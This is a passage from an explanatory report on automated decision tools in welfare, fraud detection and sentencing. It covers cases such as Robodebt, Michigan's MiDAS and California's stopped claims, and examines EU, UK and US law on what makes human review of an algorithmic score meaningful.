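Australia used similar averaging in the Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts rather than scoring risk. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and charged them for the difference. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm it did. Michigan's results suggest that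 restoring human review would have helped only if officials could reject the average and look for the payslips.

### Staff who noticed

Some staff in Michigan noticed a pattern in the errors, unlike staff at the Allegheny hotline. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan records that the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automated findings switched off around August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

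The rise in fraud findings was easier to see than a wrong weight in a formula. In May 2015 Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, who worked with claimants, wrote to the federal labour department that the share of overpayments Michigan's unemployment agency attributed to fraud had risen from about 10% to more than a third. The automatic decisions still continued for almost two years. The agency had some financial reason not to hurry. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reported that the fund receiving its penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

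Since August 2015, staff have made every fraud finding. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, and a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, later led to a further $20 million settlement. Claimants had waited nearly nine years for that settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In the separate federal case, a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, according to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023).

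Michigan's health department has since started using AI to help staff review food-benefit cases line by line, as Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past* (2026) reported in March. Employees use it to check payments before they go out, so they can correct a mistake before it becomes a debt. But a new federal law makes states pay part of the cost of these benefits according to their error rates, which gives the department a financial reason to act on whatever the tool flags.

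### California's stopped claims

At the end of 2020, California's Employment Development Department brought in Thomson Reuters to screen unemployment claims it was already paying, because criminals had been claiming pandemic benefits in other people's names. The department then stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims, far too many for staff to have examined individually beforehand. Claimants had to prove their identity or eligibility before payments resumed.

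California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises state lawmakers, reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that about 600,000 of the stopped claims, or 55%, proved legitimate. The true share could be higher, because some people with legitimate claims might have found another job, missed the message or given up before completing the check.

This is a lower error rate than MiDAS had, but the two figures measure different things. Michigan's is the share of formal fraud findings that the agency later withdrew, while California's is the share of flagged claims that turned out to be genuine. A flag that is correct as much as 45% of the time could be a very good reason for an official to review a claim, but it is a much weaker reason to stop an unemployed person's payments before an official has reviewed the claim.

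## What the law counts as a human decision

California stopped payments on far more unemployment claims than its staff could have examined beforehand, so few lawyers would dispute that those decisions were automated. A decision is harder to classify when an official looks at a score and approves the corresponding action, because the score may have determined the outcome even though the official's name is on the letter.

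Whether a decision counts as human matters because some legal systems give people extra rights when a decision is automated, such as the right to an explanation or to a new decision by a person. People can lose those rights if an official took part in the decision. An agency therefore has a reason to include an official even if that official changes nothing. Courts and lawmakers have said a fair amount about how much the official must do, but much less about what the official must be able to see.

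### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if a contract requires such a decision, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Governments mostly need the last exception. The regulation's preamble mentions that such a law could authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion.

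In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude any decision that an official had clicked to approve. They said that human involvement counts only if it comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A Polish job-centre clerk had the authority to change a profile, but it is less obvious that someone who cannot see how a program reached its result is competent to correct it.

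The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the inputs and weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got a proper explanation of the refusal from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to explain because it had made no decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A benefits reviewer who receives a flag without an explanation is in much the same position as that lender.

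The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends heavily on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse applicants in almost all cases. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so it is unclear how closely officials must follow a score before the rule applies. It would probably have applied to Polish clerks, who changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, but might not have applied to Dutch childcare reviewers, who cleared more than a third of flagged claims.

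How often reviewers follow a score is an imperfect guide to how much the score mattered, because a bank might have refused most of the same people based on their payslips alone. An agency could also make its officials look more independent in court by having them reject some flags at random.

It is also uncertain whether being picked for a check is a serious enough effect. Lenders refused people loans because of SCHUFA's score, whereas a flag may lead only to a letter asking for payslips. The CJEU was also partly concerned about a gap between the organisation that calculated the score and the one that made the decision. An agency that both calculates the score and decides the claim has the formula, even if it doesn't show it to its own reviewers.

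In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the SyRI fraud-detection program without deciding whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because a report significantly affected a person's private life and the program was too opaque for anyone to check whether this intrusion was justified. People who challenge a government score on this ground do not have to prove that officials were rubber-stamping it.

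### What the person affected may learn

If a decision does count as automated, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-203/22* (2025) explains what this means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal, however easy it was to understand.

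The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how. Giving her a formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. For example, a French benefits office might tell a couple that their score would have been below the threshold if their 20-year-old child had not lived with them.

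A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access in such cases, and the EU Court of Justice found it incompatible with EU law.

An explanation like this would also help a reviewer, but the right to it belongs to the person affected, so a claimant could learn why a score was high while the official handling the claim still did not know. The claimant has this right only if the decision counts as automated. If an official really decides the case, the GDPR does not guarantee an explanation of the score that started it.

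Dutch administrative law partly fills this gap. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, describe a duty that Dutch courts developed from 2017 in cases about AERIUS, software that calculates nitrogen pollution. An authority must fully and promptly disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision, without being asked. It must also provide more general data if someone needs them for an appeal. The duty applies whether a computer made the decision or only informed it.

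A flag is not usually a decision that a person can appeal. In Dutch law, an authority's use of an algorithm is not a formal decision, so anyone who objects to it has to go to the civil courts. A parent could appeal to an administrative court against the loss of childcare benefit, but not against the model's flagging of their claim for review.

### What the reviewer must be able to check

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) comes closest to setting out what a reviewer needs. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains had challenged the screening of air passengers. Under EU rules, computers compare passengers' booking data with police databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals, and an official then checks each match. In 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five out of six people identified had been matched wrongly.

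The court concluded that the system was acceptable only if the human check worked properly. Governments must therefore give reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a match is correct and whether the automated process discriminates. A passenger must be able to understand how the screening criteria work before deciding whether to sue, and the judge must be able to examine those criteria.

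The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. According to the passage quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Staff retrained the Dutch childcare model, so it was "self-learning" in a looser sense and this ban might not have covered it.

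Few benefits reviewers could do what the court asked. Dutch childcare reviewers might have noticed how many foreign parents they were checking, but they could not see that nationality raised the score. British officials who check benefit advances do not know which cases the model picked, so they cannot tell whether it discriminates. But the ruling does not directly help these reviewers, because it interprets a directive on air passengers. The court was strict partly because that screening covers everyone who flies into or out of the EU.

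Verboeket and van den Brink describe a similar requirement in a Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships, such as those that investigate organised crime. Before a partnership passes on an automated result, a person must assess whether the result was produced carefully. A reviewer would find this hard to assess without seeing the inputs. The law also bans algorithms whose results nobody can trace and verify.

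The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broader rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and reject that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in the flight-simulator experiment knew their computer aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

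Article 14 does not expressly require a screen that lists the inputs behind each score, and the courts have not yet settled whether training and a good manual are enough for an official to interpret the output. A developer could argue that they are. An official could reasonably reply that nobody can correctly interpret a "high" rating without knowing what raised it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision was not *solely* automated, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding an official. The right might also help reviewers, because an agency that has to explain a score to claimants needs staff who understand it.

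Not every tool will be covered. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper about allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. An agency might argue that a model that only selects claims for checking does not evaluate eligibility. Tools that apply fixed rules written by people may fall outside the act's definition of AI, although a fixed rule can do as much harm as a trained model.

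Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them a few days before that date. The rules for listed uses such as benefits will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

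It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the provisions that define the framework for those systems, so an agency would probably argue that the right to an explanation is postponed too. The act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply.

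### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI, a decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The old law prohibited such decisions with some exceptions, but the new one generally allows them unless they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

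In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These safeguards do not apply if the organisation's staff are meaningfully involved in the decision. Critics therefore worry that the act encourages token involvement, especially since it does not say exactly what "meaningful" means. A minister can define the term later through regulations.

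In its guidance on AI and data protection under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office said that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. It said they should also weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. By that standard, an official who sees a score but not its inputs would struggle to show that their involvement was meaningful.

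Blind review does not fit this advice well, because officials who check Universal Credit advances cannot weigh up a recommendation they never see. But they must judge the request themselves, so a refusal probably involves more human judgement than it would if they knew the score. The decision to send the request for review is automated and involves no human judgement. The department could argue that the usual delay of about a day is not significant, but it might be for someone with no money for food.

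British benefits law offers claimants other arguments, which don't require them to prove that a decision was solely automated. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for operating them. A claimant could argue that an agency had given up this responsibility, or that its officials had treated a tool's output as a rule instead of using their own judgement. Claimants are also entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. However, they would first need to find out that a tool was involved.

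### American courts and secret formulas

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. People who object to a government score usually rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property.

Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a report rating him high risk. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept the weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers about himself used to produce the score, and that the score had not decided his sentence.

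The court required judges who use the score to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required the report to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

These warnings seem hard for a judge to act on, because a judge who reads that scores may be too high for Black defendants still does not know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. The requirement to give other reasons is also easy to meet, because a judge swayed by the score can cite the defendant's criminal record, which may be a large part of why the score was high.

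Challengers did better in two disputes over care for disabled people. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a federal court ordered it to. Experts then examined the formula and found serious flaws, including that the state had discarded much of the data meant to support it. In 2016 the judge ruled that the state had violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

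In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care that disabled people received, which nurses had previously decided using their own judgement. Nurses still visited people and asked the questions, but the program now set the hours, and many people lost a large share of their care. The nurses could see that someone needed more help but could do nothing about it, much like Polish clerks faced with a fixed list of services. Lawsuits revealed that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge blocked the system because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

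The formulas in Idaho and Arkansas largely determined what benefits people received, while the judge in Wisconsin could disregard the score. This may partly explain why the courts in the benefits cases were less tolerant. As in Europe, a person can have a weaker claim to see the formula when an official has discretion over the decision, even if the official relies on it heavily.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looked for a wider pattern in 168 disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Stewart searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 initial results, and added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases found through academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups. Each dispute had to involve a formal challenge, an algorithm that played a material part in an adverse decision, and either an outcome or enough history to classify.

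| Access to evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Still open | Success rate among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

This striking difference does not show that people win because they have access to evidence. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong, as Stewart acknowledges. Only 11 of the finished cases involved no access. One researcher did all the coding, which is also somewhat circular. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people are likely to have better cases anyway.

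The quality of the explanation seems to have made little difference. Among people with access to evidence, about 93% won whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four people who got a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Four cases are very few, but the result makes sense because someone who knows their score was 0.73 still cannot tell whether that score is correct. The only success without access to evidence concerned California's unemployment fraud screening, where the state backed down under public and political pressure.

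Stewart proposes that people should be able to change the inputs to a system and see whether the result changes. For fraud detection, a licensed representative would do this on their behalf to limit gaming. The proposal would apply even if an official made the final decision. Stewart argues that if the agency says the official reached the same conclusion independently, it should explain why it uses the score at all. An agency could answer that it used the score only to help choose which cases to look at.

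### Does the rule protect people or the tool?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The second is that the policies give governments a way to justify tools they should not use. If officials can say that a person always decides, they have less need to show that the tool works, and they can blame that person when it fails.

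Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts a tool, instead of on an official with a queue of cases. Green does not conclude that computers should decide alone.

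Reviewers can improve on automated results, so the objection about human ability is too broad if it means that they add nothing. In Colorado, child protection teams that saw a score seem to have made better choices without simply following it. The human check on air passengers removed most of the computers' false matches. In both cases reviewers had information beyond the score, but many benefits officials have no such information.

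*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, partly defends oversight along these lines. It argues that oversight can work for tools with a narrow task, because the official only has to check whether the output makes sense in a wider context, not how the tool works. But checking takes time and expertise, which agencies hope to save by using the tool. An agency that allows six minutes per case in effect limits oversight to what an official can check in that time, whatever the law requires.

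Perhaps the best argument for keeping the rules is that a person can consider facts the model has no input for. A mother can explain that she missed the letter because she was in hospital, and an official can accept this. Even with better testing before adoption, this would still be needed, since no test can anticipate every family's circumstances. Agencies would also still have the tools if the rules were abolished, and Michigan's experience with fully automated fraud findings gives little reason to expect that they would become more careful.

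One compromise is to limit which decisions the system can make alone. *AllotNet* lets its system build a queue for human review but not reject anyone. Canada's visitor visa system has a similar restriction. These limits prevent automatic refusals, but an official can still refuse someone mainly because of their place in the queue.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining different kinds of oversight. Officials would approve individual cases where the stakes are high or the people are vulnerable, while others would watch for unusual results and review the system's overall performance. Officials who must approve every case tend to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high, and reviews of overall performance reveal harm to individuals late. This combination might have caught the swapped formulas in Dutch probation, which thousands of individual reviews missed.

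Green's point about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight. There is plenty of evidence, though, that they make this promise. Verboeket and van den Brink cite a 2018 survey in which many Dutch authorities stressed that a civil servant always reviews or investigates an algorithm's results before a decision. The tax authority was still using its childcare model at the time.

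### Public registers and the promise of a caseworker

Algorithm registers, public lists in which governments describe the tools they use, are one of the main places where agencies make this promise. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a tool that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and recommends a result to a caseworker. The entry stresses that the caseworker makes the final decision.

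The researchers worked with eight people from the city, its ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. They might be short of time, and if they depart from the recommendation they may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. The researchers call the assurance "comforting but shaky". The study shows what the register leaves out, but it does not show that caseworkers at this office defer to the tool, because the researchers did not observe any caseworkers.

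The register also says that the city carried out a human rights assessment, but not what it found. The researchers were able to read the assessment, which included a question about how the city measured Avola's errors. The answer was that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. The city was not tracking them. Without a count of the errors, nobody can know how many of them caseworkers catch, so the city cannot support its assurance even if it is true.

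Many tools do not appear in any register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a study by Nieuwenhuizen that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. It also cites research showing that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Registration in the Dutch national register is still voluntary, though the government plans to make it compulsory. In Britain, government departments must now publish records of their tools, but Counsel reports that the Public Law Project had found only minimal public information about six of the nine welfare tools on its list.

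Registers can still be useful inside an agency. De Troya and colleagues cite research suggesting that filling in the form makes organisations take stock of their tools and think about the risks. The public would learn more about human review if an entry also gave the number of recommendations caseworkers had rejected, what they could see when rejecting them, and how often a later check had proved them right.
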